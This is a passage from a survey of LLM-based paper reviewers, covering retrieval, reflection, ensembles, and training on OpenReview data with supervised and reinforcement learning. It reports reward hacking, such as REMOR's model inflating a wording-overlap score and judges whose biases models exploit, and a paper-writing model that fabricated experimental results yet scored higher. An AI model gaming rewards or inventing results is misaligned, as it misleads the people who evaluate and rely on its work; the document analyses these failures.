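| Model | Coverage without retrieval | Coverage with retrieval | Correctness without retrieval | Correctness with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 22.4% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 15.9% | 16.7% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
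| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.2% | 22.7% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| SEA-E (fine-tuned) | 26.1% | 27.1% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| CycleReviewer-70B (fine-tuned) | 22.0% | 15.2% | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| OpenReviewer-8B (fine-tuned) | 6.0% | 3.2% | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The best model, SEA-E, covered only 27.1% of the points human reviewers raised. SEA-E and the related model SEA-S had the highest coverage, perhaps because their training data included reviews from language-processing conferences. Several other fine-tuned models failed to follow the instructions, and some produced repetitive text or empty comments.

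Retrieval lowered coverage for 14 of the 19 models, whereas adding two example evaluations to the prompt raised it for all 11 general models. But each model received only five titles and abstracts, with no full texts, from three language-processing conferences held between 2019 and 2022. The search could not return a preprint from early 2023 or a paper from a machine learning conference. The result is a reason for caution about adding a few loosely related abstracts to a prompt, but it doesn't show that a thorough search would fail.

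### Whether retrieval improves the verdict

NovBench comes closest to a controlled test of retrieval against expert judgements of novelty. The complaints about AAAI's automated reviewer showed that access to search is not enough by itself.

In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to assess the novelty of 182 ICLR 2025 submissions. Their system compares each submission with the 20 most relevant papers from its citations and five keyword searches. Its conclusion about novelty matched a human reviewer's 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 62.8% of the time. Agreement with human reviewers was 46.8% for OpenReviewer, which has no retrieval, and 51.5% for DeepReviewer, which searches the literature.

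These systems use different backbone models and prompts, so the differences in their results can't be attributed to retrieval alone. In Afzal and colleagues' system, replacing a simple prompt with a detailed one raised agreement from 24.7% to 71.5%. The detailed prompt told the model to verify the authors' account of earlier work and to examine each contribution separately. Adding the other stages raised agreement by less than five percentage points. Afzal and colleagues don't report results for the detailed prompt without the retrieved papers.

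The 75.3% is probably too high as well. Afzal and colleagues designed the prompt from reviews of the same 182 papers, and GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, condensed the human comments and judged whether the two matched. Three PhD students were less positive, preferring the system's assessment to a human reviewer's in 36% of comparisons and calling 41% a tie. The system was also more favourable than the human reviewer in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in 3.0%. It may have missed important earlier papers, or the model may simply be lenient.

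In another of their tests, keyword search alone found only 32% of the ten papers that the full system ranked highest, so many of the best matches came from the submission's own reference list. But the submission's authors may well not have cited a paper that overturns their novelty claim, so a test of retrieval should count cited and uncited papers separately.

The ablations in *MemoNoveltyAgent* don't isolate the effect of retrieval either. Removing the library of ICLR contributions lowered the average score from 9.30 to 9.03 out of 10. Removing the library along with the claim-by-claim analysis and the step that checks statements against their sources lowered it to 8.34. An LLM judge gave these scores for qualities such as depth and faithfulness, not for reaching the right verdict. *ScholarPeer*, whose agents also search the literature, did test adding search to its baseline reviewers.

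Experts are hard to replace when judging novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts and two LLM judges compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions from real papers. The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, and the LLM judges agreed with each other 52% of the time, but an expert and an LLM judge agreed as little as 22% of the time. The experts noted that many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were less original.

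Current models can also disagree about novelty when they use the same search tool. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched arXiv for work similar to 415 proposed experiments. Claude labelled 28 of them (7%) close variants of existing work. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 115 close variants and 2 equivalent to existing work (28% in total). Claude may have missed relevant papers, or GPT-6.1 Sol may have counted weaker similarities. Having both models judge the same set of retrieved papers would separate these explanations, and experts could then decide which similarities matter.

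## Adding self-reflection and ensembles

With self-reflection or an ensemble, the model mostly goes over the same paper again, either to correct its own review or to write several reviews and combine them. Unlike a literature search, this adds little information from outside the paper. A builder can add either one to any of the designs described so far, but each extra pass takes about as much compute as the first.

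### The reflection loop

Self-reflection usually runs as follows:

1. **Draft.** The model reads the paper and writes a review.
2. **Critique.** The model receives the paper and its draft, and checks whether each criticism is accurate, specific and important.
3. **Revise.** It rewrites, removes or adds criticisms, and may change the score.
4. **Stop.** The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the critique finds nothing to change.

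The second pass is most likely to help when it brings in evidence that the first pass lacked. Suppose a paper reports a test statistic of t = 2.10 with 38 degrees of freedom and p = 0.004, and the draft review flags the p-value as suspect. If the critique step recomputes the p-value in code, it gets p = 0.042, and the review can give the correct number. If the model only rereads the sentence, it has no new evidence, and it may soften the objection to "the statistics need clarification" or delete it. A program that looks up quotations, like OpenNovelty's, is another outside check.

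*ReviewGrounder* (2026) offers some evidence for such checks. One agent in its reviewer compares claims about the experiments with the paper's tables and figures. Removing that agent lowered the reviews' total score on eight criteria from 10.77 to 10.09, the lowest score in the ablation. The drop is modest and also reflects the loss of whatever else the agent contributed.

Without an outside check, reflection can make answers worse. *ARBITER* (2026) tested it on 1,319 school mathematics questions. In one run, the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer fell from 91.4% to 88.0% after self-review. The accuracy of the consensus of 25 sessions rose from 94.8% to 95.0%, but that gain did not replicate, and in a later run a broad self-review lowered accuracy. This evidence is only indirect for paper reviewers, because a review has many separate points, not one right answer like a mathematics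 question.

Reviewing systems have both kept invalid criticisms and lost valid ones. MARG's refinement stage failed to delete an invalid comment in nearly half of the conversations that its developers examined. The AAAI-26 system's final reviews omitted at least 13 planted errors that an earlier stage had found, and its self-critique may have caused some of these omissions. A sensible rule is to let the critique step delete a criticism only if it can produce a passage or calculation that contradicts the criticism.

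### Combining several reviews

The reviews in an ensemble shouldn't influence one another. Each way of combining them has a weakness. An average is sensitive to one extreme score, while a vote doesn't reflect how strong each reviewer's opinion is. A model that writes a meta-review can weigh the arguments, but it can also make mistakes.

The simplest ensemble runs one model several times with the same prompt. The reviews differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so combining them evens out chance, such as whether a run missed an appendix table. Varying the prompt or persona can also even out the effects of any one wording. Using different backbone models evens out still more, because one model may be more lenient or weaker at mathematics than another.

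An LLM's rating of a paper can depend heavily on chance. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini, an older model, rate the abstracts of 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions three times. Only about 42% of the variation in single ratings came from stable differences between papers, so averaging several ratings should sort the papers more consistently.

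Ensembles can also find more problems. *Beyond Imitation* combined one to six reviews of each paper and measured how well they detected planted contradictions. The second review brought the largest gain for most distances between the contradictory statements, and detection was still improving at six. But pooling more reviews can also add false criticisms.

### How much averaging removes

Suppose k reviews each give a score, the error in each score has variance V, and the errors of any two reviews correlate at r. The variance of the summed errors is kV + k(k − 1)rV, because there are k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of rV each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

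variance of the average = V × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Adding reviews shrinks only the second term. The table shows the remaining variance as a fraction of a single review's.

| Reviews averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the errors are independent, averaging five reviews cuts the variance to 0.20 of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68, which reduces the typical error by about 18%, and five more reviews barely help.

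The formula also leaves out constant bias. Averaging reduces random variation, but if a model rates every paper two points too high, the average of a hundred of its ratings will also be two points too high. A builder can correct a constant bias by moving the cutoff for acceptance, but that won't fix a mistake that every run makes about a particular paper.

r is hard to estimate, because measuring errors requires knowing each paper's true quality. The correlation between two reviewers' scores is a poor substitute, since two accurate reviewers would also give similar scores.

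### The AI Scientist's reviewer

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes machine learning papers. An automated reviewer built on GPT-4o grades the papers. The model receives the paper's extracted text, the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and one example review. It fills in the review form and then reflects on its answers for five rounds. After the system collects five such reviews, the model acts as an area chair and combines them in a meta-review. This takes 31 calls per paper if each round of reflection is a separate call after the draft. Generating a review cost $0.25 to $0.50.

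On 500 ICLR 2022 papers, the full procedure predicted 70% of decisions correctly, while always predicting "reject" would have scored 59%. In the ablation, reflection and the example review each added about two percentage points. The five-review ensemble did not substantially change accuracy, although Lu and colleagues note that it can reduce variance. One would expect accuracy to change little if the five reviews shared most of their errors.

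The example review may have raised accuracy only by making the reviewer stricter. Accuracy rose from 68% to 70%, but the share of accepted papers that the reviewer wrongly rejected also rose, from 67% to 76%. Most of the papers had been rejected, so a stricter reviewer gets more of them right. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers. It fell from 61% to 60% with the example. When Lu and colleagues instead accepted every paper with a score of at least 6, the example raised balanced accuracy from 63% to 65%. All these differences are within the margins of error.

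Lu and colleagues also closely examined one of the papers the system wrote. They judged that the reviewer had only partly identified the paper's real shortcomings, which required knowledge of the field to see. Extra passes by the same model are unlikely to supply knowledge it lacks.

The later version, in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, uses o4-mini and keeps the five reviews and the meta-review but drops the reflection and the example. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. Human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment also reached 66% when one committee's decisions were scored against the other's.

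The reviewer and the human committee had similar totals but tended to make opposite errors. The reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected 2025 papers, compared with the committee's 17%, and rejected 17% of the accepted ones, compared with the committee's 52%. At those error rates, it would accept about 60% of all submissions to a conference with ICLR 2026's 27.4% acceptance rate. The test may also have been slightly too easy, because the accepted papers were final versions, which their authors could improve after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions.

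The team tried several other versions with o4-mini before settling on this one:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 72% | 45% | 15% |
| One review, one round of reflection | 72% | 47% | 16% |
| One review, two rounds of reflection | 70% | 39% | 18% |
| Three reviews and a meta-review | 66% | 43% | 15% |
| Five reviews and a meta-review | 77% | 42% | 9% |
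| One review, told to reject when uncertain | 73% | 18% | 41% |

The margins of error on balanced accuracy are 10 to 13 points, so the five-review version's lead could be due to chance. It scored 69% in the larger test, below the 72% that a single review scored here. Telling the reviewer to reject when uncertain cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18%, while adding four reviews cut them only to 42%. Changing the prompt or cutoff evidently helps an overly lenient reviewer more than enlarging the ensemble does.

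### ReviewerToo's personas and meta-reviewer

Sahu and colleagues gave reviewers different personas instead of repeating one prompt, and used gpt-oss-120b for every reviewer. The table shows how often individual personas and several combinations matched the accept-or-reject decisions on the ICLR 2025 submissions they tested. Always predicting "reject" would have matched about 55% of those decisions.

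| Reviewer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9% |
| Default | 70.6% |
| Pedagogical (values clear explanation) | 70.3% |
| Empiricist | 67.6% |
| Critical | 53.6% |
| Permissive | 46.8% |
| Average of all personas | 64.8% |
| Majority vote of theorist, pedagogical and empiricist | 71.2% |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% |
| Meta-review of theorist, pedagogical and empiricist | 74.8% |
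| Meta-review of those three and a base reviewer | 61.2% |
| Meta-review of all personas | 81.8% |

A majority vote among three personas (the theorist, the pedagogical reviewer and the empiricist) was right 71.2% of the time, slightly less often than the theorist alone. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 78% of the time, so the personas tended to make the same mistakes.

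The meta-review of all personas came close to the average human reviewer's 83.9%, though the human reviewers had an advantage because their reviews helped determine the decisions. Besides combining the personas' opinions, the meta-reviewer checks their claims against the manuscript and a summary of related literature, discards unsupported ones, and rates the significance of the rest. Its input also includes a simulated author rebuttal and ICLR's guidelines for area chairs. This extra information and checking may largely explain its lead of nearly seven points over the vote.

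The meta-reviewer was also erratic. Adding one base reviewer to the three personas lowered its accuracy by more than 13 points, so builders should test the exact panel they plan to use. *Generative Adversarial Reviews* (2024) found that randomly chosen personas gave inconsistent decisions, while those based on past reviewers' histories or chosen by a small neural network did better.

### Errors that AI reviewers share

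Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Those reviews resembled one another slightly more than the other reviews did, even when they were about different papers.

The effect was larger when they had GPT-5.1 and a Claude model review 60 of the papers. On a measure of textual similarity where identical texts score 1, AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 and human reviews 0.81. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. Similar wording doesn't prove that reviewers found the same flaws, but the gap in similarity scores widened when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions. Kim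 and colleagues compared individual criticisms and found that 21% overlapped between AI reviewers and 3% between humans.

The scores show a similar pattern, correlating at 0.49 among AI reviewers but only 0.15 between AI and human reviewers. Noise in the human scores lowers the second figure, but much of the AI reviewers' agreement is apparently about things that people don't see in the papers. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI scores rose after a model rewrote papers' style without improving the science. An ensemble would have the same weakness if all its members respond to style in the same way.

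In real ICLR reviews, human scores still predicted acceptance better than AI scores after averaging. On 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, the averaged human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the averaged AI score. The human scores may have had an advantage because area chairs could have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written.

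*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, so whether they agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent answers. Similarly, reviewers who all object to an obvious flaw don't necessarily share a bias. The low correlation with human scores is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the similarity between AI reviews.

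### Panels of different backbone models

A mixed panel should have a lower r than repeated runs of one model, but its members can differ so much in strictness that a simple vote or average is misleading. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 ICLR 2027 submissions in October and November 2026. Five are language models, and the sixth, Jev, is a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. The table shows their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, when every paper stated that its authors had used no AI.

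| Reviewer | Average rating | Papers rated weak accept or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

A majority vote of these six reviewers would accept at least 74% of the papers, because the four lenient ones could outvote the two strict ones. Replacing two of the lenient reviewers with strict ones would reverse most of those decisions. Converting each reviewer's ratings to ranks before averaging them removes the differences in strictness.

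The models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. So models can make the same complaints and still disagree about which papers are better. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, and the rest could come from the models making different errors, which a panel could average out. Leysen and colleagues ran their tests while the papers were still under review, so they had no decisions to check the rankings against.

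Tests on other tasks suggest that an ensemble may do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote can't recover a right answer that only a few models give, and it would likewise miss a fatal flaw that only one reviewer finds.

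One remedy is to give the better models more weight. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) weights three models' marks by each model's accuracy at the institution concerned, and also tries a plain average and a median. It warns that the gain from any method of combining marks is limited by how independent the models' errors are. Independence alone may not be enough. Huang and Zhou found that the errors in direct ratings and head-to-head comparisons of papers were partly independent, but averaging the two did not reliably improve the results.

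None of these studies compares a mixed panel of paper reviewers with an equal number of runs of its best member. A builder can make that comparison on papers with known flaws, using a separate set of papers to choose the best member so that chance in the selection doesn't inflate its score.

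## Training a reviewer model on OpenReview data

Unlike self-reflection and ensembles, training on past reviews changes the backbone model itself. Builders usually start from a small open model that they can run on their own computers. The first trained reviewer models imitated human reviews. Later ones learned from a score for the whole review, and the newest learn from a score that depends on whether each criticism is right.

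### The data and its defects

For each submission, OpenReview can supply the paper, its reviews and scores, the rebuttal, the discussion, the meta-review and the decision. Most datasets built from it cover only ICLR, so a model trained on them learns what machine learning reviewers care about but little about how other fields judge papers.

The reviews also vary in quality. Some reviewers misread the paper or write a few generic lines, and their scores reflect a lot of personal opinion, as the NeurIPS 2014 data showed. A builder can drop reviews with low self-reported confidence, but a confident reviewer can still be wrong.

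A less obvious defect is that a dataset may pair a review with a different version of the paper from the one reviewed. Suppose a reviewer complained that the invented paper on image classifiers never compared its method with the strongest rival, and the authors then added the comparison. Pairing the revised paper with the original review teaches the model to call a comparison missing when the paper contains it. *Re²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier review datasets can't rule out this mismatch. To avoid it, *Re²* uses the last version uploaded before each venue's submission deadline. The dataset contains 19,926 initial submissions and 70,668 reviews from 24 conferences and 21 workshops, along with 53,818 rebuttals and discussions.

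### Learning to predict the human review

In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a paper and learns to predict the human review one token at a time. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(token t of the review | the paper, the review's earlier tokens)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words the reviewer wrote, whether or not those words are true. If a reviewer wrongly claimed that a paper has no ablation, training on that review makes the model more likely to make the same claim.

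The training loss also weights every token equally. In a 500-token review of the invented paper, the sentence comparing the 90 and 30 training passes might take up 30 tokens. The other 470 would include headings, a summary and a request for more datasets, most of which are easier to predict. The model can lower its loss a great deal by learning how reviews usually sound and how often reviewers ask for baselines, without learning to find the mismatch. Wu and colleagues likewise say that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches style and structure. Shin and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o may have learned to criticise novelty in this superficial way.

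### OpenReviewer and CycleReviewer

For *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, starting with the 2022 conferences. They used the earliest version of each paper they could find and kept only reviews by confident reviewers, which left about 79,000 reviews. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these took about 34 hours on 64 A100 GPUs. They discarded the appendices, so the model never saw the evidence for criticisms that depended on them and may have learned to make such criticisms without evidence.

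OpenReviewer's main success was avoiding inflated scores. On 400 newer papers, its average rating was 5.4 out of 10, the same as the human average, while four prompted models of the time averaged between 6.9 and 8.1. Its ratings differed from each paper's average human rating by 0.96 points on average, compared with 2.34 for GPT-4o.

But giving every paper the same score might have done equally well. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2. If that describes the papers' average ratings, and they roughly follow a bell curve, giving every paper 5.4 would also produce an average error of about 0.96. The result shows that OpenReviewer learned the right overall level for its scores, but it is weak evidence that the model can separate good papers from bad ones. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, was also asked which review agreed better with the human ones, and it chose OpenReviewer's over those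 of the other models in at least 60% of cases. Idahl and Ahmadi acknowledge that similarity to human reviews may not always mean quality.

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained CycleReviewer on 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers to imitate a whole review committee. It writes several reviews in a row, from the harshest reviewer to the most favourable, followed by a senior reviewer's summary and a decision. It then averages the reviewers' scores. Its average score error was 26.89% lower than that of individual human reviewers.

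Part of that advantage comes from the noise in a single person's score. Jiang and Ng found that two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.41 for ICLR 2025. By a rough calculation, at that correlation a program that gave every paper the same average score would have an error about 12% lower than a human reviewer's, when both are measured against the average of three other reviewers.

Weng and colleagues also used CycleReviewer to train a model that writes papers. The writing model produced three papers from each list of references and learned to prefer the one that CycleReviewer scored highest. To save time, the researchers had the model fabricate its experimental results. Its papers averaged 5.36 in simulated reviews, above the 5.24 for preprints by human authors. This shows that a paper can earn a higher score from such a reviewer without containing any real evidence, though human reviewers can't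 always detect invented results either.

### DeepReviewer's intermediate steps

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepReview*, tried to teach a model the steps that lead to a review as well as the review itself. OpenReview doesn't record those steps, so they had other models write them for 13,378 submissions to ICLR 2024 and 2025:

1. **Novelty check.** Qwen2.5-72B wrote three questions about the paper's originality. A search returned about 60 related papers, and another model wrote a report from the ten most relevant.
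2. **Multi-perspective review.** Qwen read each human review with the authors' reply and turned its criticisms into concrete suggestions.
3. **Verification.** Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking looked for evidence in the paper for each comment and gave the comment a confidence level. Qwen then wrote a new meta-review.

Qwen also removed examples that were incomplete or contradicted themselves. Zhu and colleagues then trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to produce the steps and the final review. The training data is therefore partly synthetic, and DeepReviewer could have learned mistakes that Qwen or Gemini made.

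Users can choose how many steps the model runs. Fast mode writes only the final review, using about 3,000 output tokens. Standard mode adds the multi-perspective review and verification, bringing the total to about 8,000, and Best mode also adds the novelty check with a live search, bringing it to about 14,500. The rank correlation with human ratings was slightly higher in Best mode than in Fast mode (0.355 vs. 0.326), but Best used almost five times as many output tokens.

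In March 2025, DeepReviewer had the highest rank correlation of the systems in its test, 0.36 on ICLR 2024 papers and 0.40 on ICLR 2025 papers. DeepSeek-R1, prompted with The AI Scientist's reviewing instructions, reached 0.33 and 0.32. DeepReviewer predicted 64.1% of the 2024 decisions correctly, compared with 56.3% for always predicting "reject". On the 2025 papers, the figures were 68.8% and 68.9%.

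Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, acting as judge, preferred DeepReviewer's reviews of ICLR 2024 papers to those of OpenAI's o1 in 88% of comparisons. The same model had checked the comments in the training data, so it may have favoured reviews that followed its own way of checking. All of the rival models are now old, so we can't infer from these win rates how DeepReviewer would do against a current one.

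Zhang and colleagues later ran the three fine-tuned reviewers on the same 1,000 papers from Re².

| | OpenReviewer | CycleReviewer | DeepReviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size tested | 8B | 8B | 14B |
| Training data | 79,000 reviews, ICLR and NeurIPS | 4,189 papers with reviews, ICLR 2024 | 13,378 papers with partly synthetic reviews, ICLR 2024 and 2025 |
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 54.2% | 67.9% |
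| Average score error | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.10 |

Only DeepReviewer beat the 60.2% accuracy of accepting every paper. Re² covers conferences that also appear in the three models' training data, so some of the models may have been trained on some of the test papers. DeepReviewer's lead could come from its extra steps, its larger model or its newer data. *ScholarPeer* has since reported low variety and low win rates for fine-tuned reviewers.

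### Rewarding whole reviews

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several reviews of a paper. A program or another model gives each review a score, called the reward, and training makes reviews like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because this doesn't require an ideal review to copy, the model can in principle become better than the reviewers it first learned from. In practice, it learns whatever raises the reward, even if that doesn't make the reviews better.

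*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) builds its reward from nine measurements. Eight are the shares of the review's sentences that contain particular elements, such as criticism, praise or a suggestion. The ninth, METEOR, measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the paper's. None of the nine depends on whether a criticism is true. The sentence "The two methods had equal training budgets, which is a flaw" would count as criticism, just as the real objection to the invented paper would.

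Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one 7B model with equal reward weights and another with weights estimated from only 130 samples of people's choices between reviews. The estimated weights gave overlap 8.67 of 9 points and criticism 0.01. The second model learned to increase overlap, and its reviews became too long, redundant and hard to follow. Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred the equally weighted model's reviews, which earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews. No outside experts compared the reviews, so the higher reward doesn't show that they were better than human ones.

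Using an LLM judge for the reward makes it less mechanical, but the judge's biases then become part of the training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term. For example, if a judge gives long reviews higher scores, the model can increase its reward by writing more. A judge's instructions can also set the wrong goal. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) instructs an LLM judge to equate quality with similarity to the human review, so a review would get no credit for a real flaw that the human missed.

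Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, combined a judge with a reward for accurate ratings. A separate model first searches arXiv for related work, and their 7B model then writes a review and a rating from the paper and the search results. Half of the reward depends on whether a judge prefers the review to a reference review. The other half depends on whether the review has all its required parts and on how close the rating ŝ is to the average human rating s:

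rating reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / (2σ²))

The constant σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. With σ = 1, a model that rated every paper 5.5 would earn a reward of at least 0.88 out of 1 on any paper with an average human rating between 5 and 6, whatever its review contained. Many of the training papers were in that range. When Zeng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, the model's ratings collapsed to around 6. They prevented this by fine-tuning first and by giving the model more papers with very high or very low ratings.

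On 472 ICLR 2025 papers, reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.34 to 0.63. This result is not directly comparable with DeepReviewer's 0.40, because Zeng and colleagues chose papers spread evenly across the rating scale, which are easier to rank than ordinary submissions. An LLM judge from another model family rated the reviews' analytical depth at 3.99 out of 5 before reinforcement learning and 4.18 after. Without the judge in the reward, depth was 3.96, so rewarding accurate ratings alone did not deepen the criticisms.

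### How PaperCritic defines a good criticism

A reward for a whole review doesn't distinguish the review's good criticisms from its bad ones. Some newer systems use authors' replies to do this. GoodPoint, for example, uses them to identify criticisms that are valid and actionable. But Goldberg and colleagues found that authors are biased judges of reviews of their own papers.

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, instead judged every criticism by two definitions:

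- A criticism is sound when everything it assumes is true, judged against the paper or what is known in the field. Otherwise it is unsound.
- It is substantive when it gives at least moderate reason to doubt one of the paper's main claims or the central evidence behind that claim. Smaller concerns don't count.

These definitions come from a study in which seven AI researchers rated criticisms and explained their ratings. In the invented paper, the objection about 90 and 30 training passes is both sound and substantive. A complaint about a misspelled caption may be sound but isn't substantive. A complaint that the paper never reports the number of passes isn't sound, because the appendix gives it.

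The reward uses precision and recall. Let Q be 1 for a criticism that is both sound and substantive, and 0 for any other:

precision = (sum of Q over the review's criticisms) / (number of criticisms)

recall = (reference criticisms that the review also makes) / (number of reference criticisms)

reward = F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reference criticisms are sound, substantive criticisms that people or a model have already made of the paper. Suppose there are ten, and a review makes eight criticisms, of which four are good and together cover five of the ten. Precision and recall are both 0.50, so the reward is 0.50. Adding four bad criticisms would lower it to 0.40. Cutting the original review to a single good criticism that covers one reference would lower it to 0.18. The reward therefore discourages the model from adding bad criticisms or making only one safe point.

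### Labelling 23,215 criticisms and training on them

Ryu and colleagues collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62.4% of them and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 then rated 27.1% of the criticisms sound and substantive, 27.9% sound but not substantive, and 45.0% not sound. The 45.0% consists of 25.9% rated clearly unsound and 19.1% rated uncertain.

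They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on only the sound and substantive criticisms, so unlike in ordinary imitation, it did not learn from criticisms labelled as bad. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote six reviews per paper, and smaller models calculated the reward. One, trained to reproduce GPT-5.4's verdicts, judged soundness, and another judged substantiveness and matched criticisms to the references.

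The table gives results on 100 test papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. F1 is an average over papers, so it differs from the F1 computed from average precision and average recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic-4B | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
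| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning only | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |

Ryu and colleagues also trained two versions of the same 4B model with rewards for whole reviews. One was rewarded for reviews that a judge preferred, and the other for wording similar to reference criticisms. Both versions reached an F1 of 23.7, so most of PaperCritic's gain came from the new reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

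The ablations show what the model does when part of the reward is missing.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without matching to references | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Without the soundness check | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Without the substantiveness check | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

Without matching, nothing pushed the model to cover different problems, and it missed 90% of the reference criticisms. Without the soundness check, it covered as many reference criticisms as with it, but 87% of its own criticisms were bad. The quality of the check also mattered, as F1 fell to 19.7 when an untrained 4B model did it.

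The training also helped on papers from outside machine learning. On 50 papers from PeerReview Bench, which come from *Nature* and its sister journals, the 4B model's F1 rose from 22.7 before this training to 26.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 58.7 after reinforcement learning. Ryu and colleagues didn't run any frontier models on that test, and they changed its inputs, so their 58.7 isn't comparable with the scores Kim and colleagues reported.

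### How far to trust PaperCritic's lead

The lead over the best frontier models is small for a test of 100 papers. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash it is 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.8 to 12.6, so it could be due to chance. Against Claude Opus 5 it is 6.0 points (0.3 to 11.8). The test included no OpenAI model, and the results come from single training runs. An 8B version trained the same way reached only 34.9, which suggests the method needs careful tuning.

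OpenAI's models influence almost every part of the measurement, since GPT-5.2 wrote many of the criticisms and GPT-5.4 labelled them all and graded the main test. Calculating from the published shares, GPT-5.4 rated about 52% of GPT-5.2's criticisms sound and substantive, but only about 12% of the human ones. The prompt explains some of that gap, because it told GPT-5.2 to focus on what mattered for the paper's main contributions, while human reviewers also raise small points. But GPT-5.4 rated only about 42% of the human criticisms sound, whereas the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged even the lowest-rated human reviewers correct 79% of the time. Those reviewers worked for different journals, and PaperCritic's scale is stricter because it counts uncertain criticisms as not sound. Still, GPT-5.4 may well have rated the human criticisms too harshly, or those from a model in its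 own family too leniently.

Two checks count against this worry. Three PhD students labelled 226 criticisms, and their labels correlated with GPT-5.4's (0.62) about as well as with one another's (0.60). When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the test instead, PaperCritic scored 44.4, DeepSeek 33.3 and Opus 5 33.1, so the ranking doesn't depend on using GPT-5.4 as the grader. But the second check used the same references, and GPT-5.2 wrote 73% of the sound and substantive criticisms in the dataset, so high recall largely means finding what GPT-5.2 found.

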